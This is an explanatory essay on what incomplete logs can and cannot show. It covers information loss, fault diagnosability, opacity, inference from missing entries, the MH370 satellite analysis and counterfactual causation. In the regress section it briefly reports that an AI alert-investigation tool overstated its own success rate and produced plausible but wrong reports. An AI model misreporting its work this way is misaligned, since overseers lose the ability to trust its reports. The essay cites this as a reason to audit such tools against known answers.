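|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 9.9 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 68% | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 57% | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 51% | 1.04 | 0.0002 |

Sober and Steel mention the statistician Richard Royall's convention that evidence is strong if the likelihood ratio is at least 8. The sign's ratio falls below 8 in the thirteenth minute. By 13:40 it is 1.3, so the sign's position is almost worthless as evidence, even though nobody has removed the sign or tried to deceive anyone.

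The Markov chain convergence theorem shows that this kind of loss is very general. The mutual information between past and present approaches zero, and does so exponentially fast, in any system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions:

- **Constant transition probabilities.** The chance of each change stays the same over time. If someone locks the corridor at 12:10 and the flips stop, the sign remains 91% reliable for as long as the corridor stays locked.
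- **Irreducibility.** The system can eventually get from any state to any other. If the sign can jam for good in either position, it is more likely to end up jammed in its noon position than in the other one, so some information survives forever.
- **Aperiodicity.** The system doesn't run through its states in a fixed rhythm. It is enough that it can always stay where it is for a step. If the sign flipped every minute without fail, anyone could count back to noon.
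- **The Markov property.** Given the state at one time, earlier states make no difference to the probabilities of later ones. This fails if a colleague remembers the noon position and tends to put the sign back.

When a condition fails, total loss is no longer guaranteed but can still happen. For example, if the sign can jam only at "out", it will eventually get stuck there whatever it showed at noon.

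Sober and Steel's main example is a population of fixed size in which each individual has trait A or trait B. At every step, one individual reproduces and one dies. Without mutation, the population eventually becomes all A or all B and stays that way, so the process isn't irreducible. If everyone now has A, we can compare the hypothesis that everyone had it long ago with the hypothesis that only 5% did. When the traits don't affect survival or reproduction, the likelihood ratio is 100/5 = 20 in favor of the first hypothesis, even after infinite time.

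Natural selection can change the ratio greatly. In Sober and Steel's formula for selection of constant strength, the parameter *c* is below 1 if selection favours A and above 1 if it opposes A. With *c* = 0.9, the ratio in this example drops to about 2.4, because A would probably have taken over anyway. With *c* = 1.1, it rises to more than 22,000, because A could hardly have spread from 5% against selection. Darwin made a similar point about fins, which are weak evidence that whales and fish share an ancestor because any animal that swims benefits from them. Likewise, if a spring pushes the office sign towards "in", finding it at "in" is weak evidence of its position at noon.

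Copies can offset the loss. Suppose there were 101 identical signs at noon and passers-by flipped each one independently. At 13:40 each sign would have only a 57% chance of being right, but the majority would be right about 91% of the time. Copies made from a single sign at 13:30 would help less, because they would all share any error that sign had by then. In evolution, branching lineages serve as copies, so an older event isn't always harder to recover. Sober and Steel note that a hundred living descendants can carry more information about a remote ancestor than about a more recent one from which only two of them descend.

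Within a single chain of causes, however, lost information can't be recovered. Suppose the sign's noon position affects a photograph taken at 13:40 only through the sign's position at 13:40. Then, by the data processing inequality, the photograph can't contain more information about the noon position than the sign's position at 13:40 did, and enhancing the photograph can't add any.

This is consistent with Lewis's view that the complete state of the world retains traces of everything. Fingerprints on the sign might reveal every flip, but a manager who sees only "in" or "out" has no access to them. How much he can recover depends on what he can observe and how fast it changes, and the theorem's limit at infinity does not give the rate. The same theorem applies to a dispute that starts within ten minutes and one that starts after two hours, although the two cases are very different.

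### Diagnosability

Engineers face a version of this problem when they design machines that may develop hidden faults. They usually know more than a historian does about what each fault would cause, so they can work out in advance whether later readings will reveal it. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) shows how a later observation can narrow down what state a system was in earlier. In one example, after an observer sees event *a* twice, the system may be in state 4 or state 6. If event *c* comes next, the system must have been in state 6, because *c* can't occur in state 4.

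A fault is *diagnosable* if, within some fixed number of steps *D* after it occurs, the observations so far settle that it happened, meaning that every history with the same observations contains the fault. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes this condition as G(*e* → Xᴰ K P *e*). In words, at every point in every history (G), if the fault *e* occurs, then *D* steps later (Xᴰ) the observer knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P).

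Bollig's lecture notes compare four simple systems. One can think of each as a machine that sends a reading at every step. The observer sees the readings but not any fault. In all four, a machine without a fault sends normal readings forever.

| System | Readings if a fault occurs | When can the observer establish the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Normal at the fault and for one more step, then warnings forever | Two steps after the fault |
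| S₂ | Normal forever | Never |
| S₃ | Blank at the fault, then normal forever | Immediately |
| S₄ | Normal for any finite time, then warnings forever | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

Suppose S₁ has a fault at step 3. The readings through step 4 are all normal, as they would be without a fault. The first warning arrives at step 5. No fault-free history contains a warning, so every history that fits the readings now includes a fault. The same happens no matter when the fault occurs, so S₁ is diagnosable with a delay of two steps.

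In S₂, waiting doesn't help the observer, because for every history with a fault there is a fault-free history with exactly the same readings. Bollig proves that a system is not diagnosable within *D* steps exactly when some faulty history and some history that is still fault-free produce the same observations up to *D* steps after the fault. S₄ is not diagnosable within *D* steps for any *D*, even though each fault eventually shows, so an observer who has seen no warning can never conclude that the machine is sound.

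With S₁ she can draw that conclusion after a short delay. A fault at or before step 8 would have caused a warning by step 10, so a normal reading at step 10 shows that the machine had no fault up to step 8. Bollig proves the general result for a single observer. If every fault shows within *D* steps, then whenever the system is fault-free, the observer can establish that it was fault-free up to *D* steps ago. A fault that doesn't appear in the readings after *D* steps didn't happen, so a diagnosable system gives its observer something close to a completeness guarantee.

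This symmetry can fail when several observers keep separate records. In another of Bollig's examples, each fault sends a signal to one of two observers, and it could be either. One of them therefore always learns of a fault, but neither can rule one out from her own record, because the signal may have gone to the other. To rule out a fault, they would have to pool their records.

Engineers can check diagnosability before a machine runs. Yin describes a method that puts two copies of the system's model side by side and follows every pair of histories with matching observations. If the pair can loop forever with a fault in one copy and none in the other, the system isn't diagnosable. The computation grows only polynomially with the size of the model. But the model has to describe the effects of faults correctly. If some faults in a real machine of type S₁ also disable the warning light, normal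 readings no longer show that the machine is sound.

### Opacity

Sometimes a designer wants to prevent observers from recovering an event. A system is *opaque* with respect to a secret event if every history containing the event has a counterpart without it that produces the same observations, so an observer can never establish that the event happened. Bollig suggests a system in which observers can see general activity, such as logins, but can never be sure that someone opened a confidential file. If the hidden event in S₂ is a secret rather than a fault, S₂ is opaque for the same reason that the engineer cannot detect the fault.

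No system can be both diagnosable and opaque for the same observer and event unless the event never happens, but a system can be neither. If a machine sends warnings after some faults but keeps producing normal output after others, it isn't diagnosable, because the observer can't detect every fault, and it isn't opaque, because the warnings reveal some of them.

*Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) surveys several kinds of opacity. *Current-state opacity* prevents an observer from ever being sure that the system is currently in a secret state. She might still work out later that it was in one, much as later readings reveal the fault in S₁. *Infinite-step opacity* prevents this however long she watches. *K-step opacity* prevents it only for the next *K* steps, which may be enough if the secret soon stops mattering.

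These definitions protect a secret only against certainty. If the secret event's innocent counterpart is very rare, the observer may still infer that the secret event almost certainly happened. Under basic opacity, she may also be able to establish that the event didn't happen, so a designer who wants to hide both answers needs a stronger, two-sided condition.

Opacity also depends on what the observer knows about the system. Yin considers a supervisor, a controller that keeps a system's secret by blocking some of its behaviour. An observer who doesn't know how the supervisor works must allow for innocent histories that the supervisor would have blocked. An observer who does know can rule those histories out, and may then be able to establish the secret. In the same way, the manager could rule out the lunch outing if he knew that the side door was locked.

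The same event can be diagnosable for one observer and opaque for another if they see different things. A firm could give its auditor the data from the readers at both doors and give visitors only the data from the front door. Yin describes research on choosing which observations to release so that outsiders learn as much as possible without being able to establish the secret.

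## What does an observation model add, and how can it be checked?

The badge log doesn't settle whether Dana went out for lunch, but the manager may still want to know how likely it is. To work that out, he needs to know how often a lunch outing leaves no entry, which depends on the doors, the reader and Dana's habits.

### From histories to probabilities

A full observation model gives the probability of each possible log under each possible history, written *P*(*ℓ* | *h*). In the examples so far, each history had exactly one log, so every probability was 0 or 1. With probabilities between 0 and 1, the model can also describe a badge reader that misses one badge in fifty, or a receptionist who sometimes writes down the wrong door.

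A claim such as "Dana went out" covers many histories, so the probability of the log under the claim is an average over them:

*P*(*ℓ* | *A*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *A*) *P*(*ℓ* | *h*)

In the earlier example, this probability was one half for a log with no midday entries, because Dana used the side door both ways on half of her outings. It depends on her habits as well as on the reader, so an engineer can't determine it by testing only the reader.

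Bayes' rule combines the observation model with what people believed before they saw the log. For a claim *A* and its rival *B*, it says:

*P*(*A* | *ℓ*) / *P*(*B* | *ℓ*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*ℓ* | *A*) / *P*(*ℓ* | *B*)]

In words, the odds after seeing the log are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

The observation model supplies only the likelihood ratio. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Halpern and Pucella give the example of a coin that is either fair or double-headed and lands heads 20 times in a row. The likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million, in favour of the double-headed coin. But if the coin was drawn at random from a barrel with a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, the odds that it is double-headed are only about 1 to 1,000. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat evidence as a function that turns a prior probability into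 a posterior one. They add that there may be no reasonable way to choose the prior, for example when security software must judge whether a user is an intruder. Such software can still report how strongly the evidence favours one claim over the other.

### Inference from silence

Suppose Dana goes out for lunch on 20% of days, and the log never contains a false entry. The log's *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of her outings that leave a midday entry. The probability of finding no midday entry is therefore 1 − *c* if she went out and 1 if she stayed in. Before the manager looks at the log, the odds of an outing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If there is no midday entry, they become 0.25 × (1 − *c*).

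| Catch rate | Odds of an outing after silence | Chance of an outing after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 30% | 0.175 | 14.9% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Counting days gives the same result. Over 1,000 days, Dana goes out on 200 and stays in on 800. A log that records 90% of her outings misses 20, so there are 820 days with no logged outing, and she was out on 20 of them, or 2.4%. If the log records only 30%, it misses 140 outings, and she was out on 140 of the 940 days with no logged outing, or 14.9%.

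Two honest people with the same log can therefore disagree. Dana, who thinks she nearly always uses the front door, may put the catch rate at 90%. The manager, who has often seen people slip out at the side, may put it at 30%. They agree on the entries, the prior and Bayes' rule, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. If they can agree only that the catch rate is between 30% and 90%, they can conclude only that the chance of an outing is between 2.4% and 14.9%. They could get a single figure by assigning probabilities to the catch rates. For example, if 30% and 90% are equally likely, the average catch rate is 60% and the chance of an outing is 9.1%. But they would then need a reason for those probabilities.

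A longer log doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose the log records a midday outing on 18% of days over several years. We would expect this if Dana goes out on 20% of days and the log records 90% of her outings, or if she goes out on 60% of days and the log records 30%. The chance that she was out on a day with no recorded outing is 2.4% in the first case and 51% in the second. The manager can estimate only the product of the two rates from the log, and so has to learn at least one of them from another source.

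If a log can contain false entries, the observation model also needs a rate for them. Suppose a colleague borrows Dana's badge at midday on 1% of the days when she stays in. With a catch rate of 90%, a midday entry then raises the chance of an outing from 20% to 96%. With a catch rate of 30%, the chance rises only to 88%, because a larger share of the entries come from the colleague.

### Why a missing entry is not a record of absence

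A missing entry shows that something didn't happen only when the catch rate is 100%, though people often draw that conclusion anyway. A completeness guarantee provides that rate, and many databases assume it by design. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the software treats anything the database doesn't contain as false. This makes sense for an airline's table of its own flights, because a flight that isn't in the table is not on sale. It makes less sense for the visitor table at Dana's office, where a receptionist may forget to add someone. The alternative is the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement missing from the database may be true or false.

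In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) proposes that people who investigate groups of AI agents make this choice explicitly for each kind of record. Han's evidence bundles list the records, where they came from, and the scope within which they are complete. For example, a log might be complete for the reports the agents considered in one decision. Outside that scope, a missing record never counts as evidence of absence.

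When records are lost, the scope of a log's completeness guarantee has to shrink. Suppose the office's log is guaranteed to contain every exit, and it records Dana leaving at 11:40. If someone deletes that entry but keeps the guarantee, the log appears to prove that she stayed in. Han therefore allows a completeness claim to be kept after a deletion only if the remaining records still cover its scope. Under this rule, losing records can change a definite verdict to "unknown" but can't reverse it.

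Trusting the people and machines that keep a log doesn't guarantee that the log is complete either. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of software that searches computers' activity records for signs of intrusion, points out that an honest logger can lose records when it reaches its capacity, and that an attacker can change or delete records in the moment between an event and its storage. Heinzl and Nissl checked the assumptions of 38 recent papers. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the evidence or left its manipulation out of scope. None of the 38 stated which of its conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

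Delayed records can overturn claims of absence. If the side door had a reader that sent its entries to the server only at midnight, a manager who searched the log at 18:00 and found no midday exit would have to wait before concluding that there was none. Heinzl and Nissl suggest stating how late a record can arrive, so that people know when a finding becomes final. A late but true record can overturn a finding that Dana's badge passed only twice that day, but not a finding that it passed the front door at nine.

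Events can also cause the loss of their own records. Suppose a logger records 99% of file copies on a quiet machine but often fails when the disk is busy. Large copies make the disk busy, so the logger records only half of them. If the prior chance that someone made a large copy is 20% and the log shows none, an investigator who uses the 99% figure will lower that chance to 0.2%. The correct figure is 11%. Statisticians describe such data as *missing not at random*. Deliberate deletion is a more extreme case, because people have most reason to delete the entries that matter.

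A visible gap may itself be evidence that the event happened. Suppose an hour of the log is missing on 50% of days when somebody copies files, but on only 5% of days when nobody does. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a gap raises a prior probability of copying of 20% to 71%. If gaps are equally common on both kinds of day, the probability stays at 20%. An investigator therefore needs to know why the records are missing. Courts have separate rules on what to infer when a party has lost records.

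*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of security alerts at a large internet company, names lossy compression, unreliable collection and deliberate removal by attackers as causes of missing data. In one case, a computer downloaded an archive containing a file disguised as a text document, renamed the file and ran it as a program. The records contained no entry for the program reading that file. Tools that follow recorded links backwards from the alert ended at ordinary processes such as the Windows file manager. The study's tool found the connection from the text of the commands, which mentioned the renaming.

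### Two monitors with one source

How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it fails independently of the first. Suppose an office has two monitors, each of which catches 70% of outings. If they fail independently, both miss an outing with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always fail together, for example because both read the same sensor, they both miss 30%, and the second monitor adds nothing. If the prior probability of an outing is 20% and neither monitor records one, the probability falls to 2.2% with independent failures and 7.0% with shared failures.

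Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Suppose a shared sensor detects 80% of outings and passes them on to two monitors, each of which independently records 87.5% of what it receives. Each monitor still catches 70% overall. Both miss an outing if the sensor fails, or if the sensor works and both monitors fail, so together they miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21% of outings. However many monitors the office adds to this sensor, it will still miss at least 20% of outings, because none of them can record what the sensor doesn't detect.

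Two monitors' individual catch rates don't show how much their misses overlap. If each misses 30% of outings, they might miss exactly the same ones, or completely different ones, in which case at least one monitor catches every outing. To find out, someone has to test the monitors together on the same events or trace where each gets its data.

Positive reports need the same care. In one of Han's test tasks, a team of AI agents must choose between two answers, Beta and Delta. Two independent reports support Beta with a weight of two each. Two reports support Delta with a weight of three each, but both are copies of one news story. If the agents count the copies separately, Delta wins six to four, but if they count the story once, Beta wins four to three. In one run, the step that admits reports counted both copies, but a later agent noticed the duplication, so the team answered Beta.

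The final answer is a poor check on how the agents handled their evidence. Han deliberately broke the rules for admitting reports in 72 runs, and the team still answered correctly in 43 of them. Checking only the runs with wrong answers would have caught the other 29, or 40%. These were constructed tasks, so the figure may be very different elsewhere.

### The satellite log of flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 7 March 2014 (UTC) with 239 people on board. It lost contact with air traffic control about 40 minutes later. *The Search for MH370* (Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues, 2014) explains how engineers at the satellite operator Inmarsat inferred much of the aircraft's later path from records that contained no positions.

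The aircraft's satellite terminal kept exchanging short messages with a ground station in Perth for about seven hours after the loss of contact. Most of these messages were routine. If a terminal had sent nothing for an hour, the network sent a message to check whether it was still connected, and the terminal replied. The terminal didn't have to report its location, because the satellite served its whole region with a single beam. But the ground station stored a timing value and a frequency value for most of the messages.

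The timing value, or *burst timing offset*, recorded how long after the start of its time slot a message arrived. The further the aircraft was from the satellite, the longer the signal took. The engineers calculated the distance as follows:

distance from satellite to aircraft = ½ × speed of light × (timing offset − bias) − distance from satellite to Perth

The bias is a fixed delay in the equipment. It was estimated from 17 messages that the aircraft sent in the half-hour before take-off, when its position was known. With this estimate, the formula gave the distance for each of those messages to within 9 km.

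The points on the Earth at a given distance from the satellite form a ring. The engineers shortened each ring to an arc by leaving out places the aircraft could not have reached in time. For the first part of the flight, they could compare the arcs with positions from the aircraft's transponder, and the two agreed well.

A compatible flight path had to cross every arc at the right time, but a great many paths did. The satellite was roughly above the equator, so a point to the north and its mirror image to the south were about equally far from it. The aircraft could therefore have flown towards Kazakhstan or deep into the southern Indian Ocean. If it had circled, it could have ended up almost anywhere on the final arc.

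The frequency value, or *burst frequency offset*, made it possible to choose between north and south. It is the difference between a message's expected and actual arrival frequencies. Motion changes the frequency of a received signal (the Doppler effect). The aircraft's terminal corrected for its own motion, but the correction assumed that the satellite stayed at a fixed point above the equator and that the aircraft wasn't climbing or descending. The satellite moved 2,412 km north and south each day, so the correction left a small error. The error didn't matter for communication, but it depended on where the aircraft was and which way it was flying.

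Here the engineers used the observation model in its natural direction, from history to log. They took a possible flight path and calculated the frequency values it would have produced, then compared them with the recorded ones. The calculation added up six effects:

- the Doppler shift between aircraft and satellite
- the Doppler shift between satellite and ground station
- the correction made by the aircraft's terminal
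- changes in the satellite's own frequency
- the correction made by the ground station
- a fixed bias, which they again estimated from messages before take-off

From 18:30 UTC onwards, the recorded values were much closer to those for a southern route. The Malaysian authorities published this result on 25 March 2014.

The first version of the model had faults. The ground station's correction system was not designed for a site south of the equator. Technicians had got it working by entering a northern latitude, which made it correct by the wrong amount. The satellite also passed through the Earth's shadow during the flight, which cooled the device that set its frequency. Inmarsat could measure the combined effect because it routinely sent a reference signal of known frequency through the satellite. The engineers also studied other flights, found that most values recorded just after a terminal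 logged on were unreliable, and discarded those values.

They then tested the model on flights with known paths, including earlier flights by the same aircraft and flights by other aircraft at the same time. One of these, flight MH21 from Kuala Lumpur to Amsterdam, took a path close to the possible northern route for MH370. The model predicted MH21's frequency values to within about 7 hertz.

An error of 7 hertz is small enough to tell a northern route from a southern one, but too large to locate a wreck. For a single message, it makes the heading uncertain by ±28° or the latitude by ±9°, about 1,000 km. Ashton and colleagues built one route that matched five of the recorded values to within 2 hertz and ended near 34.7° south, 93.0° east. They stressed that many other routes were just as valid.

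*Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (Davey, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) describes how Australian defence scientists turned this range of routes into a probability distribution for the aircraft's final position. They combined a prior based on radar data, an observation model for the timing and frequency values, and a model of how airliners cruise and turn. They also updated the distribution as ships searched the seabed. An unsuccessful search of an area is much like a silent log, with a catch rate equal to the chance that the search would have found a wreck there. For example, if an area had a 50% chance of containing the wreck and a search would have found it 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to about 9%.

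Nobody has yet found the main wreckage of flight MH370. Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 square kilometres before stopping in January 2017, according to Primera Hora's *Reanudan la búsqueda del vuelo MH370 desaparecido hace casi 13 años*, and the company Ocean Infinity searched again in 2018. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it covered about 7,571 square kilometres of a new 15,000-square-kilometre site, also without a confirmed find, according to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up* (2026).

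Malaysia has extended the contract to 30 June 2027 so that Ocean Infinity can search the rest of the site. Malaysia will pay the company $70 million if the search finds wreckage and nothing otherwise, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). In early December 2026, the airline's family support centre announced that the search would resume on 6 December. The transport ministry had not confirmed this when The Straits Times published *MH370 families hope resumed search will finally bring answers after 12 years*.

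The cause is also unknown. The official 2018 report concluded that someone had probably manipulated the controls deliberately to take the aircraft off course but could not determine who, according to The Rakyat Post's *12 Years Since MH370 Disappeared, Here’s The Search Update So Far* (2026). Even the last minutes are in dispute. On one analysis, the frequency values of the final two messages suggest that the aircraft was falling fast and accelerating downwards, but *Final two MH370 communications suggest controlled eastward descent* interprets the same messages as signs of a controlled descent.

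### The regress objection

The manager's estimate of 14.9% is only as reliable as the catch rate used to calculate it. Suppose he estimates that rate by pointing a camera at the side door for a month. He then needs an observation model of the camera that describes how often it misses people. That model needs evidence too, and so on. If every model depends on another, it may seem that nobody can ever justify one.

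Heinzl and Nissl separate whether a program applies its rules correctly from whether its output describes what happened on the computer. Researchers can prove the first mathematically. For the second, even with better software, they need evidence about the sensors and about what an attacker could have changed.

One reply is that people can calibrate a model on events they already know about. If the manager's assistant walks out by each door several times and notes the times, the manager can compare her notes with the log. He still has to assume her notes are accurate, but that is much safer than guessing the catch rate, and he doesn't need a theory of why the log misses things. Likewise, the Inmarsat engineers could calibrate their model on the aircraft's position before take-off, which they knew without using the satellite data. People can check clocks in the same way, against events whose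 time they know from another source.

The precision of the estimated catch rate depends on the number of known events. If the log recorded 90 out of 100 known outings by Dana, a standard 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 83% to 94%, and the absence of an entry lowers the chance of an outing to between about 1.5% and 4%. If it recorded nine out of ten, the interval is 60% to 98%, and the chance of an outing when there is no entry is between 0.5% and 9%.

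The test events also have to resemble the event in dispute. The manager can learn little from outings on ordinary days about a day when Dana had a reason to avoid the reader. Davey and colleagues tested their method on six flights, all north of the equator, but MH370 apparently flew far to the south. This mismatch matters less for deciding whether the plane flew north or south, because the tests cover the kind of flight that the data seem to exclude. Estimates of its exact position in the south are more affected, because people have to trust that the same physics applies there.

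The known answers must not come from the system under test. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, an existing AI tool for investigating alerts reported its own success rate as high. When people audited its reports, they could verify only 64.7% as successful; the tool had been producing plausible reports that were wrong.

Another reply is to use independent channels. If a badge reader and a camera work in different ways and agree about 50 outings, neither is likely to be badly wrong, even if the manager can't prove that each is reliable. Investigators confirmed that some of the debris that washed ashore in East Africa and on Indian Ocean islands came from MH370. This supports a crash in the Indian Ocean without relying on the model of the satellite signal. Several organisations, including Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board, also checked the frequency model independently.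 But they used the same satellite records, so their agreement protects against mistakes in the calculation more than against errors in the data.

The manager is also assuming that the reader and the camera fail independently, but a power cut could stop both. He can investigate this assumption by finding out what the two devices share. He only needs to show that a shared failure is too unlikely to change his conclusion.

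People can also look for conclusions that hold under every plausible model instead of choosing one. If Dana goes out on between 10% and 30% of days and the log records between 30% and 90% of her outings, the chance that she went out on a day with no recorded outing is between 1% and 23%. This range is wide, but it may be enough if the manager would act only on a chance above 50%. Similarly, if two clocks can each be wrong by up to 30 seconds, people can put two events in order without knowing the exact errors, provided the recorded times are more than a minute apart.

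Fahland, Denisov and van der Aalst (2021), in *Inferring Unobserved Events in Systems with Shared Resources and Queues*, derived such bounds for airport baggage systems, which have sensors at only some points. Suppose a sensor records a bag at the end of a conveyor belt at 10:03, and the belt takes at least a minute. The bag must have been on the belt by 10:02, though no sensor recorded it there. Bags on a belt also can't overtake each other, so a record of one bag limits when its neighbours could have passed. The researchers combined these constraints to calculate the earliest and latest possible times for each unrecorded event. They compared the results with the true times on artificial logs, but could only estimate the errors on real logs, where the true times were unknown.

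These bounds still depend on which models people consider plausible. For example, the calculated times may be wrong if a worker moves a bag further along the belt by hand. A sceptic can always ask for a wider range, and eventually the range is too wide to be useful. But some conclusions hold however wide the range is. If the log has no false entries, silence can't make an outing more likely than it was before, whatever the catch rate. To reject that conclusion, the sceptic has to argue that a midday entry is more likely on days when Dana stays in than on days when she goes out.

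## Can a log show why something happened?

Suppose the manager finds camera footage of Dana leaving by the side door at 11:40. A courier came at noon with a parcel, found nobody to sign for it and took it away. The manager now knows what happened, but he also wants to know whether Dana's absence caused the failed delivery, and whether she was avoiding the courier or just having lunch. The first is a *counterfactual* question, one about what would have happened if something had been different, in this case if Dana had stayed in. The second is a question about motive. Even a complete account of the day may leave both open.

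### What a complete history leaves open

Suppose the office's records are so good that only one history fits them. Dana and the receptionist have always gone to lunch together. The courier has delivered whenever both were in and left without delivering whenever both were out. He may need Dana's signature or the receptionist's.

| Who is in | If he needs Dana's signature | If he needs the receptionist's |
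|---|---|---|
| Both | Delivers | Delivers |
| Neither | Leaves | Leaves |
| Only Dana | Delivers | Leaves |
| Only the receptionist | Leaves | Delivers |

The office has records of many days when Dana and the receptionist were both in or both out, but none of a day when only one of them was in. Both explanations therefore fit every entry. They differ on what would have happened if Dana had stayed in while the receptionist went to lunch.

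The earlier criterion still applies, but each candidate must now include both a history and a causal model, which describes how the outcome would change under different conditions. A log settles a counterfactual question if every such pair that fits the log implies the same answer. Here only one history fits the records, but two causal models fit them and imply different answers, so the log does not settle the question.

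Another ten years of records won't help if Dana and the receptionist keep having lunch together. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. If the observations never include the situations in which two causal models differ, no method that uses only observations can reliably choose between them, however much data it has. They also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, their outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time.

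The remedy is to intervene, as Khanzadeh and colleagues do. They choose an experiment for which the remaining models predict different results, run it, discard the models whose predictions were wrong, and repeat until no permitted experiment could distinguish the models that are left. This works only if the true model was among the original candidates. In some of their tests, the classifiers bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, and twenty further random experiments refuted 69% of the conclusions about that component.

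The manager could run such an experiment by asking Dana to stay in one day while the receptionist goes out. He would learn whose signature the courier needs, but he would have to assume that the courier followed the same rule on the day of the lost parcel. People who investigate computer systems have an advantage because they can often rerun a program with one thing changed, though they first need to know which program ran.

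### A trading system with no record of its versions

In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe a case in which nobody could establish why something happened. They studied QuantPits, a live system that recommends Chinese shares to buy and sell. According to its operator, AI agents made most of the changes to its software, while people set the tasks, supervised deployment and decided which trades to make.

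In the year to 30 September 2026, the account gained 11.1% while the CSI 300, a broad index of Chinese shares, fell 6.1%. The account lost 14.8% from March to June while the index rose 5.7%, then gained 15.2% from July to September while the index fell 12.5%. This may have happened because a model handled market conditions badly, then recovered when conditions changed.

That explanation holds only if the same model was in use throughout. The records show changes to how the software loaded predictions and combined its models in March, new model settings in May, and a new way of putting the models' scores on a common scale in June. But the date on a software change is when someone recorded it, which may differ from when the live system started using it. Nobody had kept a complete record of which version produced each recommendation. The operator also sometimes replaced a recommended share,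 for example when it wasn't possible to buy it, so the account's returns don't measure the recommendations alone.

Liu and Chen separate four levels of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

| Level | Example from the trading system | What the claim needs | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed outcome | The account lost 14.8% from March to June | A record of returns | Yes |
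| 2. Symptom relative to a reference | Recommended shares did worse than similar shares in April and June | A stated comparison, period and set of shares | Only for some measures |
| 3. Attribution to a subsystem | The poor results are associated with the prediction loader | Records of what ran, and a comparison with alternatives | No |
| 4. Causal root cause | A change to the loader caused the loss | An experiment or a justified counterfactual comparison | No |

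Level 2 already depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The account lost 4.3% in March but still beat the index, which lost 5.5%. In June, a month the researchers picked after seeing the results, about 95% of 5,000 simulated portfolios that ranked shares at random did better than the account. Over the whole year, only about 1% did as well.

Simulations could also test some explanations, such as the one that the system had traded too much. Keeping the holdings of 2 March unchanged would have lost 16.7%, while the account lost 15.5% over the same period. But in a simulation starting in April, keeping the holdings unchanged did better than the account, so the simulations don't support a general claim that less trading would have helped.

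Liu and Chen use a hypothetical example to show what better records would add. It is based on a real change to the prediction loader, the part of the software that fetches the models' predictions. After the change, the loader looked in a separate place for each type of model instead of one shared place. Suppose an archive contains a recommendation, the resulting trades and the loss, but nothing that links the recommendation to a version of the loader. The archive is then compatible with either version having produced the recommendation, so it doesn't determine which one did.

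Suppose someone finds a reliable record that links the recommendation to a particular run, along with the exact code, settings and data it used. This settles that the new loader produced the recommendation, but not whether the old loader would have avoided the loss. If the firm still had both loaders and the original data, it could run both and compare their recommendations. To compare the losses, it would also have to work out which trades the operator would have made and how the portfolio would have changed afterwards.

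Liu and Chen say only that the real archive doesn't establish which version was responsible. They don't claim to have proved that it leaves the version undetermined, because they didn't construct two histories that fit the archive but have different responsible versions. Xue and colleagues similarly left some of their partial logs "unclassified". Liu and Chen recommend saving a link from every recommendation to its run, and from every trade to its recommendation, but have not yet tested whether this improves diagnosis.

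### The probability that an exposure caused a harm

When nobody disputes the facts of a case, people can sometimes use data about other cases to estimate the probability of a cause. Suppose 30% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 12% of those not exposed. If Ann was exposed and fell ill, the *probability of causation* is the probability that she would have stayed well without the exposure. Dawid (2014), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, uses these figures for a court's question about one exposed person. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, analyse the same figures for a headache that went away after an aspirin.

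Among 100 people like Ann, 30 would fall ill if all were exposed, and 12 would if none were. Nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed, so the data don't show how many people belong to both groups. If all 12 are among the 30, the exposure causes the illness in the other 18, which is 60% of the 30. If the 12 are different people, whom the exposure would protect, it causes the illness in all 30. The probability of causation is therefore between 60% and 100%.

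In general, if the risk is *p*₁ with exposure and *p*₀ without it, the bounds are:

max(0, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁)

If exposure more than doubles the risk, the lower bound on the probability of causation is above 50%. Dawid and colleagues note that experts often rely on this in court to show that causation is more likely than not. But a smaller increase in risk doesn't show that the probability is 50% or less. If the risk is 18% with exposure and 12% without it, exposure multiplies the risk by only 1.5, but the probability of causation could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

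The range of 60% to 100% depends on several assumptions:

- The two risks are accurate, as they might be if they came from a very large randomised trial.
- Ann would respond like the people in the trial, given everything the analyst knows about her.
- There is no *confounding*, so whether someone was exposed carries no information about how they would respond. This fails if people in poor health avoid the chemical, for example.
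- There is a fact about what would have happened to Ann without the exposure, and people agree on what "without" means. She might otherwise have worked with a different chemical.

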